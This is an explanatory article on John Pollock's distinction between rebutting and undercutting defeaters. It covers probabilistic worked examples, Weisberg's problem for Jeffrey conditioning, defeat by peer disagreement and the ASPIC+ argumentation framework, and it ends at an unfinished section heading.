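# Rebutting and undercutting defeaters: Pollock's two ways to attack a belief

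## Pollock's two kinds of defeater

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, a defeater is information that removes or reduces a person's justification for a belief. The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) divided defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater, or rebutter, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, or undercutter, is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Researchers in artificial intelligence later built the distinction into formal models of argument, and safety engineers use it to look for weak points in the case that a system is safe.

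*Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) illustrates the difference with a news story. A reader believes, because one website reported it, that a public official induced someone to lie under oath. If two major newspapers then independently report that the official did no such thing, the reader has a rebutter. If the reader learns instead that the website relied on a single anonymous source with a personal stake, the reader has an undercutter, which is no reason to think the official innocent but means that the website's report now gives little support to the belief.

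### Defeasible reasons

Defeaters act on defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock also called these prima facie reasons. Nobody can rationally accept all the premises of a deductive argument and reject its conclusion, but with a defeasible argument they can. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and so has a reason to believe that all swans are white. Discovering a black swan in Australia forces them to give up the generalization, but the swans they saw earlier were still white.

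Pollock thought that almost all reasoning about the world works this way. People expect dropped keys to fall because dropped things usually do, though a tornado might carry them off. Someone who reads 2:45 on one clock tower, then turns around and reads 2:45 on another, concludes that the clocks agree. This conclusion assumes that the first clock did not jump while their back was turned. Pollock argued that people could not learn this assumption of stability from experience alone. To check that a property lasts, an observer has to recognize the same object twice, and recognizing it already depends on most of its properties lasting.

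The vocabulary came from law. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that certain conditions can defeat an otherwise binding contract, and Roderick Chisholm carried the idea into epistemology in 1957, according to Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. Chisholm held that a person who seems to see something red may presume that something red is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example in which this presumption fails because all the surrounding light is red. Pollock introduced the distinction between rebutting and undercutting in a 1970 paper. He worked out a formal system for defeasible reasoning in the late 1970s but did not publish a paper on it until 1987, because he doubted that anyone would be interested. By then computer scientists had independently discovered defeasible reasoning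 and named it nonmonotonic logic. Their systems all had rebutting defeaters but mostly lacked undercutting ones, and Prakken and Horty credit Pollock's insistence for bringing these into the field.

### The definitions and the red light

*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) and *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) give essentially the same definitions. Let P be a defeasible reason for Q.

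- A rebutting defeater is any reason for denying Q.
- An undercutting defeater is any reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true.

In his favourite example, an object looks red, which is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. The observer can no longer assume that the object would look red only if it were red, because a white object would look the same in that light. But this is no reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red objects look red in red light too.

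Pollock abbreviated the denied conditional as "P does not guarantee Q". This can mislead, because no defeasible reason logically guarantees its conclusion. "Guarantee" here concerns only whether the object's look indicates its colour in the present circumstances. A reason to believe Q and a reason to believe not-Q rebut each other, but the undercutting in this case runs only one way, because the object's red look does nothing to show that the lights are off.

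Pollock later restated the account with Joseph Cruz to cover experiences as well as beliefs. When an experience is a reason to believe Q, an undercutter is a reason to doubt or deny that one would be having that experience only if Q were true. Their general definition of defeat is simpler. D defeats E as a reason for Q if E and D together are not a reason for Q. *Defeat Reconsidered* (2013) shows that, on this definition, if D and E each support Q on their own, then D defeats E exactly when E defeats D, because the combination is the same in either order. This symmetry is implausible and counts against the general definition, but the separate definitions of rebutter and undercutter can be kept even if the general one is dropped. Scott Sturgeon raises a more serious objection, which McGrath takes up, that undercutting works only in combination with beliefs about the source of one's own belief.

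Pollock held that every defeater is either a rebutter or an undercutter. His scheme takes an argument's premises as given, so it has no separate category for attacks on them.

### A worked example

Numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose someone starts with a confidence of 0.5 that a wall is red. In ordinary light the wall looks red with probability 0.95 if it is red and 0.05 if it is not. It looks red. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

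Pr(red | look) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Next comes news of a red light, under which any wall looks red with probability 0.95, whatever its colour. The 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.95, and the result falls to 0.5. Now replace the light with a witness, as reliable as the look, who reports that the wall is not red. The witness says this with probability 0.05 if the wall is red and 0.95 if it is not, so the calculation becomes

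Pr(red | look, witness) = (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5.

The final figure is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it which kind of defeater was involved. The two cases differ in the column without the look.

| New information | Confidence in "red" without the look | Confidence in "red" with the look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Red light | 0.50 | 0.50 |
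| Witness: "not red" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Red light and witness | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This suggests testing whether the new information still counts against the conclusion when the original reason is set aside. The witness's report does, since it lowers confidence from 0.5 to 0.05 on its own, so it is a rebutter. The red light on its own leaves confidence at 0.5. It is an undercutter because it lowered confidence only by weakening the support that the look gave the conclusion.

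The look multiplies the odds on red by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), and the witness divides them by 19. The light instead changes the look's multiplier from 19 to 1. A light with a weaker effect would reduce the multiplier less. If walls of other colours looked red under it only half the time, confidence would be about 0.66.

The example rests on some assumptions of independence:

- Before anyone looks, the lighting is no evidence about the colour: Pr(red | red light) = Pr(red).
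- Once the colour is fixed, the witness's report depends neither on how the wall looks to the first person nor on the lighting. Perhaps the witness read the label on the paint tin.
- The first person takes the light to be ordinary until told otherwise. If they gave a red light a 1% chance from the start, the look would raise their confidence to 0.94 instead of 0.95.

When the first assumption fails, a single fact can both rebut and undercut. Suppose the landlord fits red lamps mostly in rooms with white walls, so that a red lamp by itself lowers the chance of a red wall to 0.2. The lamp is then evidence that the wall is not red, and it also stops the wall's red look from counting as evidence, so confidence is 0.2 with or without the look. McGrath allows for such double defeaters in principle, and a stock example in artificial intelligence has the same structure. Most birds fly and Tweety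 is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies. But Tweety is a penguin, and most penguins do not fly. In the version that Prakken and Horty set out, the facts about penguins support one argument that Tweety cannot fly and another that the statistic about birds in general does not apply to Tweety.

So a fact that counts against the conclusion by itself can also be an undercutter. The test is whether the original reason still raises confidence in the conclusion once the new information is taken into account. Given the witness's report, the look still raises confidence from 0.05 to 0.5, so the report does not undercut it. The landlord's lamp is an undercutter because, given the lamp, the look doesn't change confidence at all.

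An undercutter can also turn evidence for a belief into evidence against it. Suppose a light swaps colours, so that red walls look white and white walls look red, with the usual 95% reliability. Learning about the light doesn't by itself change how confident you should be that the wall is red. But if the wall looks red, learning about the light lowers that confidence to 0.05, because looking red is now evidence that the wall is white. The light still counts as an undercutter on the test, even though confidence that the wall is red ends up lower than if nobody had looked.

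Defeaters are themselves conclusions of arguments, so they can be defeated in turn. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, which rebuts the generalization drawn from the white swans seen so far. Then Simon, whom the listener knows to be reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon does not deny that there are black swans, and Herbert might be right by accident, but Simon's remark undercuts the inference from Herbert's testimony. The belief that all swans are white therefore regains its justification. Likewise, if the lamp in the red light example turns out to have been unplugged all along, that defeater is defeated and confidence that the object is red returns to 0.95.

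### Weisberg's problem

The calculation above treats "the wall looks red" as something the observer learns for certain. That is convenient but not very realistic. Pollock, in *Epistemology*, insisted that people rarely form beliefs about how things look to them; they look at the table and judge that the cat is on it. Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, have a rule that seems to suit this picture. Richard Jeffrey proposed it for experiences that make a proposition more probable without making it certain. Here the experience directly resets the probabilities of "red" and "not red", and the probability of any other proposition A follows:

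Pr_new(A) = Pr_old(A | red) × Pr_new(red) + Pr_old(A | not red) × Pr_new(not red).

Everything conditional on the colour stays as it was, a feature known as rigidity. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that rigidity makes undercutting impossible in exactly the cases where it seems most obvious. (He called the phenomenon perceptual undermining, but it is undercutting in Pollock's sense.) Let F be the proposition that the light is red, and let F be independent of the colour beforehand. Suppose the glance raises "red" to 0.95. Then:

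1. Pr_new(F | red) = Pr_old(F | red) = Pr_old(F), and likewise for "not red", so Pr_new(F) = Pr_old(F).
2. Pr_new(red | F) = Pr_new(F | red) × Pr_new(red) / Pr_new(F) = Pr_new(red) = 0.95.

The wall's colour and the lighting remain independent after the glance, so when the observer later learns that the light is red, their confidence that the wall is red does not change, although it should drop to 0.5.

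One group of replies attributes the problem to how the case is described. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, discusses Sophia, whose confidence that a sock is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when she looks at it. Huber argues that if the only change in her beliefs concerns the sock's colour, she has no view about what caused the change. For all she believes, it could have come from eyesight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. A person in that odd state has no reason to care about the lighting, so the rule is right to leave her confidence at 0.9. Readers expect her confidence to drop because they know from the story that she used her eyes.

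Huber is right about Sophia as the model describes her, but ordinary observers do know that they are looking. The model therefore needs to include that knowledge, for example by adding the proposition that the sock appears red. In the wall example, if a red light had a 1% chance at the start, learning that the wall looks red raises that chance to about 1.9% and makes the lighting relevant to the wall's colour. Learning that the light is red then lowers confidence that the wall is red to 0.5, as it should. But Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, points out that this solves the problem only if beliefs about appearances cannot themselves be defeated in this way. The solution also relies on people having such beliefs, which Pollock thought they seldom do.

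Other philosophers keep Jeffrey's rule but change its inputs. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applied the rule to "red" and "not red" although rigidity plainly fails for that pair, and that later defeaters work normally given a suitable set of alternatives. Miller describes what such a set might be. The experience first fixes probabilities for the combinations of colour and defeater, and Jeffrey's rule applies only afterwards. Suppose the four combinations of red or not red with red light or ordinary light start at 0.25 each. After the glance, the two red-light combinations stay at 0.25, while under ordinary light "red" rises to 0.475 and "not red" falls to 0.025. Overall confidence in red is now 0.725. Learning that the light is red lowers it to 0.5, and learning that the light is ordinary raises it to 0.95.

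Weisberg had anticipated this reply and conceded that it gives the right numbers. He objected that somebody has to work out those four numbers by combining the experience with background beliefs about optics, which is the job of an updating rule. The list of alternatives would also become enormous, because it would have to include lamps, drugs, tinted glasses and every other possible undercutter. Miller answers that no version of the rule has ever gone from raw experience to belief. Its inputs are probabilities, and something outside the rule has to supply them.

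Gallow offers a new rule for evidence whose content depends on a background theory. For Sophia, the evidence might be "the sock is red" if the light is normal, and nothing if it is not. The evidence then includes the link between lighting and colour, which the later defeater depends on. Huber replies that Gallow's rule is only Jeffrey's rule applied to a finer set of alternatives. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) proposes giving up rigidity when a person learns that something is true and at the same time changes their view of what makes it true.

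Probabilities can represent undercutting, as the table above does. Weisberg's problem shows that a rise in confidence does not by itself record its source, and undercutting depends on that source. Each of the repairs adds this record somewhere, and Miller's leaves the reason why lighting matters to colour outside the updating rule. Pollock's theory includes the record from the start because it stores the argument along with its conclusion.

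### Why Pollock rejected probabilistic degrees of justification

Pollock would not have been much troubled by Weisberg's problem, since he denied that degrees of justification obey the probability calculus. He gives the example of 100 independent premises, each with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in a conclusion that needed all 100. Yet an engineer building a bridge will compute the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. Pollock concluded that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or defeasible reason, however many it uses.

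His other argument, in *Epistemology*, concerns necessary truths, such as mathematical theorems. The standard probability calculus assigns them all probability 1. But nobody is justified in believing a hard theorem merely because it is true; they need a proof, and finding the proof does not change the probability. Bayesians sometimes respond that their theory describes ideal reasoners with unlimited powers. Pollock answered that he wanted to know how real people should reason.

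The bridge example is less decisive than Pollock made it out to be. Engineers expect some measurements to be off and add safety margins, so the girder can be big enough even if several of the 100 are wrong. The weakest link principle also needs supplementing when the premises cannot all be true. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, and the principle would let a reasoner conclude from these 100 premises that no ticket wins, which is absurd. Pollock blocks this with rebutters. The claims that the other 99 tickets lose, together with the fact that one ticket wins, give a reason to think that the remaining ticket wins, and that reason is as strong as the reason to think it loses. So one should not believe outright that any particular ticket will lose, only that it very probably will.

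Despite the dispute, the two approaches are similar in simple cases. By 2001 Pollock had come to think that a rebutter too weak to defeat a conclusion still lowers its justification. If the reason for the conclusion has strength x and the rebutter has strength y, the remaining justification is x − y, or zero if y is at least as large as x. Logarithms of odds behave in the same way when the starting odds are even, which is why the look and the equally reliable witness cancel exactly.

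Pollock and Bayesians differ on how to treat reasons that agree. If two independent witnesses, each 95% reliable, both say "red", a Bayesian's probability for red rises from 0.5 to above 0.99. Pollock held that two separate arguments for a conclusion justify it no more than the stronger one does alone. He accepted that concurring testimony is often better than one person's word, but he attributed the improvement to a new reason, based on how often people are right when they agree. In a community where speakers back each other up only when they are lying, agreement would make a claim less credible.

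## How undercutting works, and what kind of defeater disagreement is

Pollock's definition of an undercutter does not mention what the person thinks their belief is based on. Sturgeon argued in 2014 that this omission was a mistake. On his account, learning that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief only if the person also thinks the belief comes from that source. A rebutter can defeat a belief whatever the person thinks its source is, so the two kinds of defeater would work in fundamentally different ways.

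### The milk taster

Sturgeon's main example is a milk taster, whom McGrath describes in a slightly revised version. She thinks she judges milk by taste alone, but in fact she relies only on smell. She concludes that a batch is fine. Someone she trusts then tells her, wrongly, that she is having random hallucinations of smell. She now has a reason to deny that the milk would smell fine to her only if it were fine, which is an undercutter by Pollock's definition. Yet it seems reasonable for her to go on believing that the milk is fine, since as far as she knows smell had nothing to do with it. If she knew that she was using her nose, she would have to give the belief up. (In Sturgeon's original she relies on taste and smell together. McGrath took out the taste because it would still be good evidence about the milk.)

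Albert Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects Sturgeon's view that undercutting requires beliefs about one's own reasons while rebutting does not. In McGrath's account of the argument, a person has a reason to believe P and an equally strong reason to believe not-P. The second reason defeats the first either automatically or only if the person also believes that the two are equally strong. Sturgeon must say that it does so automatically, because he gives beliefs about one's own reasons no role in rebutting. Casullo argues that there is then no ground for requiring such beliefs in undercutting.

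McGrath agrees that rebutting is automatic. Young children and animals can presumably have rebutters without thinking about their reasons. But this doesn't explain away the case of the milk taster. If a friend had told her that the milk was off, her confidence should have dropped whichever sense she thought she had used. Whether the news about her nose should lower her confidence does depend on which sense she thought she had used, and Casullo's argument doesn't remove this difference.

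### Inference and perception

McGrath accepts Sturgeon's verdict on the milk taster but denies that it holds for undercutting in general. He uses one of Sturgeon's own cases as a counterexample. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texas voters how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. The pollster infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican, then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. The inference is no longer reasonable, and the pollster can see this without thinking about their own mind. McGrath holds that even a pollster who wrongly believed that the conclusion rested on other evidence would lose their justification.

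The coin flips are not evidence against the 87% figure. Sturgeon points out in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* that the pollster could later accept both the figure and the coin flips if further sound polls gave the same result. But the pollster can't reasonably believe the figure on the basis of this poll.

An inference starts from a premise that the person believes, so a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion is already a reason not to draw that conclusion. Smell is different because it is an experience, and the taster need not have any belief about it. If she learns that her sense of smell is unreliable, she can conclude only that, if she is relying on smell, her belief is unreliable. To conclude that her belief is in fact unreliable, she also has to think that she is relying on smell. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat, which is defeat by a reason to think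 that one's belief has an unreliable basis. It can occur even when the person is wrong about the basis. For example, someone who thinks they used taste, and knows their taste is unreliable, has a higher-order defeater for a belief that really came from a good sense of smell.

This means that in Pollock's red light example, if the belief that the wall is red comes straight from experience, news about the lighting can defeat it only with the help of beliefs about oneself. McGrath finds that implausible. People who won't conclude that something is an eggplant because there are fakes around would explain that it looks like an eggplant but could easily be a fake. They wouldn't mention their own minds. He therefore suggests that such beliefs are inferences from how a thing looks, where its look is a property of the thing and not an experience in the viewer. If so, the red light does undercut the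 belief in Pollock's sense. News that a speaker is insincere also undercuts, if people infer what is true from what others tell them.

Perception then involves more reasoning than people seem to do when they see an eggplant, an objection McGrath mentions without answering. His division is convincing for the poll, but whether it works for perception depends on where experience ends and inference begins.

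### The restaurant bill

Much of the interest in higher-order defeat comes from the debate about disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone in an equally good position to get the question right. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) describes two friends who have eaten out together for years. They always tip 20%, split the bill equally and do the sum in their heads, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither is more tired than usual or has drunk more than usual. Christensen thinks the first diner should become much less confident in $43 and much more confident in $45, until they are about equally confident in each.

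On conciliatory views, peers who disagree should generally move toward each other's opinions, while on steadfast views it can be rational to stick to one's original opinion. A common conciliatory view is the Equal Weight View, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. Thomas Kelly rejects it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, but gives a good example in its favour. Two people have equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72. Neither should trust a reading more because it came from their own thermometer.

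### Whether disagreement undercuts

Jonathan Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, classes disagreement as an undercutter. One reliable person has judged that the bill supports a share of $43, and an equally reliable person has judged that it supports $45, so the diner should suspend judgment about what the bill supports. The diner should also suspend judgment about the share itself, because it would be odd to say "my share is $43, but I have no idea whether my evidence supports that". Matheson compares the diner to a graduate student whose proof is sound but whose professors are evenly split on whether it is. She can no longer rely on her premises, even though they entail her conclusion.

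Knoks formalizes disagreement as an undercutting defeater in *Conciliatory views, higher-order disagreements, and defeasible logic*. A default rule leads from "my best reasoning gives $43" to "my share is $43". Disagreement with a peer switches off that rule, just as learning that the lighting is blue switches off the rule from "it looks blue" to "it is blue".

Richard Feldman objected in 2005 that the two cases differ. The red light leaves in place the general connection between looking red and being red, and shows only that it can't be relied on here. Evidence of one's own error suggests that there was never a connection. Someone who learns about the light can say their belief was reasonable until then, whereas a diner who hears "$45" has reason to think $43 was a mistake from the start.

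Christensen agrees that there is a difference but thinks Feldman misidentifies it. Suppose witnesses saw a yellow Hummer near a murder, which points to Jocko because he drives one. We then learn that his Hummer was repossessed a month earlier. This is an ordinary undercutter, even though it leaves no general connection between yellow Hummers and Jocko's guilt.

Christensen's own account starts with an example about a drug. Someone solves an easy logic puzzle and is then told that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. They should lose confidence even if they are among the lucky 20%. But in that case the facts of the puzzle still entail their answer, so they have to set aside, or "bracket", reasons that remain conclusive. The Hummer case requires no bracketing, because after the repossession the evidence as a whole no longer points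 to Jocko. Christensen gives two further signs that the cases differ.

- **It depends on who is reasoning.** A friend who knows about the drug but hasn't taken it can remain certain of the same answer on the same evidence.
- **It depends on when.** A scientist is waiting for a result on Monday that would strongly support her hypothesis. On Sunday she can be confident that if the result comes in, the hypothesis is true, even if someone drugs her at breakfast. On Monday, with the result in hand and news of the drug, she shouldn't be confident. If the news is instead that a power surge has upset her instrument, she would have discounted the result on Sunday too.

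Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also separates higher-order evidence from undercutting. If the bill still supports $43, then under one correct rule the diner should believe $43, while under another the diner should suspend judgment. In a 2014 argument that Matheson sets out, she finds no satisfactory way to combine such rules and, more radically, proposes giving up higher-order defeat altogether. It could then be rational to believe something while believing that one's evidence doesn't support it.

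Matheson replies that one rule is enough, that you should believe what your total evidence supports, and that the friend's remark changed what it supports. This is easier to accept for a weather forecast than for arithmetic, because the bill and the friend's remark together still entail $43. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, suggests instead that "ought" refers to different things in different contexts, so the true answer about how to respond varies with the context.

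### The friend's answer as evidence

On a third reading, disagreement is both higher-order evidence and ordinary evidence against one's answer. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (the same title as Matheson's), point out that if the diner had not yet done the sum, the friend's "$45" would be testimony and a reason to believe $45. It is hard to see why it should stop being evidence because the diner already has an answer. Since the share can't be both amounts, evidence for $45 is evidence against $43, which makes it a rebutter. Christensen also grants that the friend's belief is partly ordinary evidence that the share is $45.

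One way to check this is to set the original reason aside, as with the red light. Suppose the share is equally likely at first to be any whole-dollar amount from $40 to $49. Each friend gets the sum right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong amounts. For comparison, suppose a drug impairs the diner's arithmetic so badly that the diner's answer is a random pick from the ten amounts.

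| New information | Confidence in $43 without the diner's own sum | Confidence in $43 with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Drug | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Friend gets $45 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The friend's answer is a rebutter because it counts against $43 even without the diner's sum. It does not undercut here, because the sum still raises confidence from 0.01 to 0.48. The drug is an undercutter because it has no bearing by itself on whether $43 is right, but it makes the sum worthless as evidence. The friend's answer would also undercut if it indicated that the diner's arithmetic was generally poor that evening.

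In the table, the diner's sum is evidence that might be wrong, like a thermometer reading. If the diner's reason is instead the bill itself, the probability of $43 given that reason is 1 in every row, because the bill entails it. This difference in reasons explains a good part of the dispute. Knoks's rule concerns the step from "my reasoning gives $43" to "$43", which the drug undercuts just as the coin flips undercut the poll. Christensen is concerned with the step from the bill to $43, which stays valid even if the diner has been drugged. Pollock held that deductive reasons can't be undercut, so he could not have said that the drug undercuts that step.

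### What follows for conciliatory and steadfast views

If disagreement only undercuts, the diner loses the reason for $43 and gains none for $45. Confidence in each returns to 0.10, as it does with the drug, and the diner should suspend judgment until someone checks with a calculator. If the friend's answer is also evidence, confidence in $45 rises to 0.48, level with $43. Christensen's verdict therefore holds only if the friend's answer is more than an undercutter. The same is true of the Equal Weight View's verdict in Kelly's example, where an agnostic with a confidence of 0.5 that God exists meets an atheist with a confidence of 0.1. On the Equal Weight View, both should move to 0.3, but a mere undercutter would give the agnostic no reason to move towards atheism.

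Chen and Worsnip argue that the third reading also makes steadfast views harder to defend. Treating disagreement purely as higher-order evidence requires three assumptions, and a steadfast philosopher can reject any of them:

1. A body of evidence justifies only one attitude to a given claim, so that two people who share it and disagree can't both be rational. Philosophers call this Uniqueness.
2. Evidence that a belief is irrational affects whether one may hold it.
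3. The other person really is a peer.

Testimony counts as evidence as long as the speaker is generally reliable. This point is strong when the other person may know something you don't, but weaker when you both have exactly the same evidence. Kelly argued in 2005 that counting opinions alongside the evidence behind them counts that evidence twice. In the restaurant, the friend's answer matters only because the diner might have miscalculated, and someone certain of their own arithmetic would learn nothing about the bill from it. So when the evidence is shared, the testimony is not wholly separate from doubt about one's own reasoning.

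*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) defends conciliation and drops the first assumption in another way, by defining peers in terms of how likely they are to be accurate. If one copy-editor finds 76 mistakes in an article and an equally good colleague finds 70, at least one of them is wrong, even if both were rational. Christensen likewise told the interview site 3:16 that conciliation rests on doubt about one's reliability, not one's rationality. Justin leaves the second assumption open and argues only that if higher-order evidence should affect beliefs at all, the conciliatory view probably follows.

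Conciliatory philosophers usually add that you can't dismiss a peer by relying on the reasoning in dispute, as in "it's $43, so she must be wrong". Critics reply that in extreme cases, such as when a colleague denies that the Black Death happened, you may surely conclude that the colleague is mistaken. Justin rules out only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. If two colleagues are peers only about common historical knowledge, one who has also read an article on the plague may appeal to it. He admits that a full account still has to deal with a colleague who has read the same article.

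Kelly's own position, the Total Evidence View, lies between the extremes. It holds that what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. Kelly objects to equal weight with a case in which the shared evidence supports a confidence of only 0.3 in a hypothesis, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Splitting the difference gives 0.8, and Kelly finds it implausible that two bad judgments could make that confidence reasonable. Matheson answers that the opinions of two reliable judges are strong evidence, though misleading in this case. Similarly, a mathematician who has checked a subtly flawed proof several times can be justified in believing the result. Kelly's view still counts the original evidence, but it is less helpful in the restaurant case, where neither friend can tell who made the mistake.

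Marco Tiozzo, in *Moral Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that disagreement often fails to defeat moral beliefs, such as those about abortion or eating meat. He holds that higher-order evidence defeats a belief only when the person concludes that their belief is irrational, because it is irrational to keep a belief while thinking it irrational. Most people who know that their moral views are contested seem not to draw this conclusion, though Tiozzo accepts that only empirical work could settle the matter.

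One worry is that people could then stay rational by being stubborn. Tiozzo replies that stubborn people may well be irrational about the status of their belief, while the belief itself remains rational. He also grants that strong evidence against a belief defeats it whether or not the person notices. If Chen and Worsnip are right that a peer's opinion is partly ordinary evidence of this kind, it counts against people's beliefs even if they decline to doubt themselves. Tiozzo would then also have to show that a peer's moral opinion is at most weak evidence about the moral question.

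## Three ways to attack an argument in the ASPIC+ framework

The two friends in the restaurant disagree about a sum, but both accept the figures on the bill. If one noticed that the waiter had charged for a dish nobody ordered, they would have a reason to reject a premise they had both relied on. Prakken and Horty explain that Pollock left such reasons out of his scheme because he only wanted to know what follows defeasibly from a consistent body of information.

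They connect this to a distinction that Gerard Vreeswijk took from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Plausible reasoning is valid deduction from uncertain premises, while defeasible reasoning starts from solid premises but goes beyond what they entail. Pollock modelled defeasible reasoning, and much later work in artificial intelligence modelled only plausible reasoning. In 2010 Henry Prakken, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, published ASPIC+, a framework that covers both. It keeps rebutting and undercutting and adds undermining, an attack on a premise. ASPIC+ developed from ASPIC, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007.

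### Premises, rules and names

ASPIC+ leaves the content of the arguments to its users. As Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, set it out, a user has to supply three things:

- **Premises.** Axioms are certain and can't be attacked. Ordinary premises are uncertain and can be.
- **Rules.** The premises of a strict rule (written →) guarantee its conclusion. Those of a defeasible rule (written ⇒) only create a presumption in its favour.
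- **Names for defeasible rules.** A rule's name is a sentence meaning "this rule applies", which other arguments can then deny.

An argument is either a single premise or the result of applying a rule to the conclusions of smaller arguments, called its subarguments. A user can represent Pollock's own system by making every premise an axiom.

The three attacks have exact definitions:

- A undermines B if A's conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise of B.
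- A rebuts B if A's conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step in B.
- A undercuts B if A's conclusion contradicts the name of a defeasible rule used in B.

Whether an argument A attacks another argument depends only on A's final conclusion. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, illustrate this with Tweety the penguin. Someone might extend the argument that Tweety does not fly to conclude that Tweety has no wings. The longer argument doesn't attack the argument that Tweety flies, but the shorter argument it contains still does.

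Strict steps cannot be attacked, since anyone who rejects the conclusion of a deductive step must also reject one of its premises. Allowing attacks on strict conclusions could also lead to contradictions. Suppose someone wears a ring, so is presumably married, but is also a party animal, so is presumably a bachelor. "Married" strictly implies "not a bachelor", and "bachelor" strictly implies "not married". If the argument for "bachelor" could attack the strict conclusion "not a bachelor", and the argument for "married" could attack "not married", the two arguments together could answer every attack on them. A reasoner could then accept that the same person is both married and a bachelor. In ASPIC+, the only way to attack "not a bachelor" is to attack "married" or the evidence for it.

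### John in Holland Park

Modgil and Prakken illustrate all three attacks with one story. We believe that John was in Holland Park one morning. Holland Park is in London, so we strictly infer that he was in London. But Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Witnesses usually speak the truth, so John was presumably in Amsterdam and therefore not in Holland Park. If "John was in Holland Park" is an ordinary premise, Jan's testimony undermines the argument that John was in London.

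Now suppose we believe that John was in Holland Park because we saw him there while jogging. This belief is the conclusion of a defeasible step from what we saw. Jan's testimony contradicts the same statement as before, but now it rebuts the argument. Whether an attack undermines or rebuts can therefore depend on how much of the reasoning someone has spelled out.

We then hear that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan is his friend. Jan has a reason to lie, so the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth doesn't apply to him. This undercuts his testimony. (That John is a suspect might also be some evidence that he was in the park, but the argument uses it only to show Jan's motive.)

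### When an attack becomes a defeat

In ASPIC+, an attack means only that two arguments conflict, and an attack that succeeds is called a defeat. Users rank arguments by strength, for example by the reliability of witnesses or the priority of laws, and a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless its target is stronger. ASPIC+ compares arguments at the point where they conflict, so it compares Jan's testimony with the argument that John was in the park, not with the longer argument that he was in London. If eyesight ranks above testimony, Jan's attack fails regardless of his motives.

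An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of how strong the arguments are. Modgil and Prakken argue that to undercut an inference is already to prefer not drawing it, and that ranking the inference above the undercutter would contradict that preference. Strength can still matter when the undercutter is itself attacked. For example, someone might rebut the claim that Jan and John are friends, and that attack's success would depend on strength.

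In Pollock's systems of the mid-1990s, every defeater, including an undercutter, had to be at least as strong as its target. Suppose Jan's testimony has strength 0.9 and the only evidence of the friendship is a rumour with strength 0.6. Under Pollock's rule, the rumour has no effect. In ASPIC+, it defeats Jan's testimony completely unless someone has an argument against the rumour. Pollock's rule seems better in this case, since a flimsy rumour shouldn't be enough to discard a good witness. But both rules are all-or-nothing, whereas in the probability calculation for the red light, a light with a weaker effect lowered confidence only partly.

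Some attacks on premises also succeed regardless of strength. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, discuss premises that people assume only because there is no evidence against them. Such an assumption has no support of its own to weigh against an acceptable argument to the contrary.

ASPIC+ doesn't specify how to rank arguments. One option, the weakest-link ordering, resembles Pollock's principle and compares the weakest premises and defeasible rules in each argument. The last-link ordering compares only the last defeasible rules. The two orderings can give different results, as in Modgil and Prakken's example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but not to professors. Suppose the evidence of snoring and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour are both weak, while the rule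 about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors. The library may then deny the professor access under the last-link ordering but not under the weakest-link ordering.

Some authors prefer the last-link result here because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. The weakest-link ordering looks better for questions of fact. For example, someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish and so presumably likes whisky, but if they love fitness, they presumably don't. In this case, doubts about the early steps should weaken the conclusion about whisky.

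### The grounded extension

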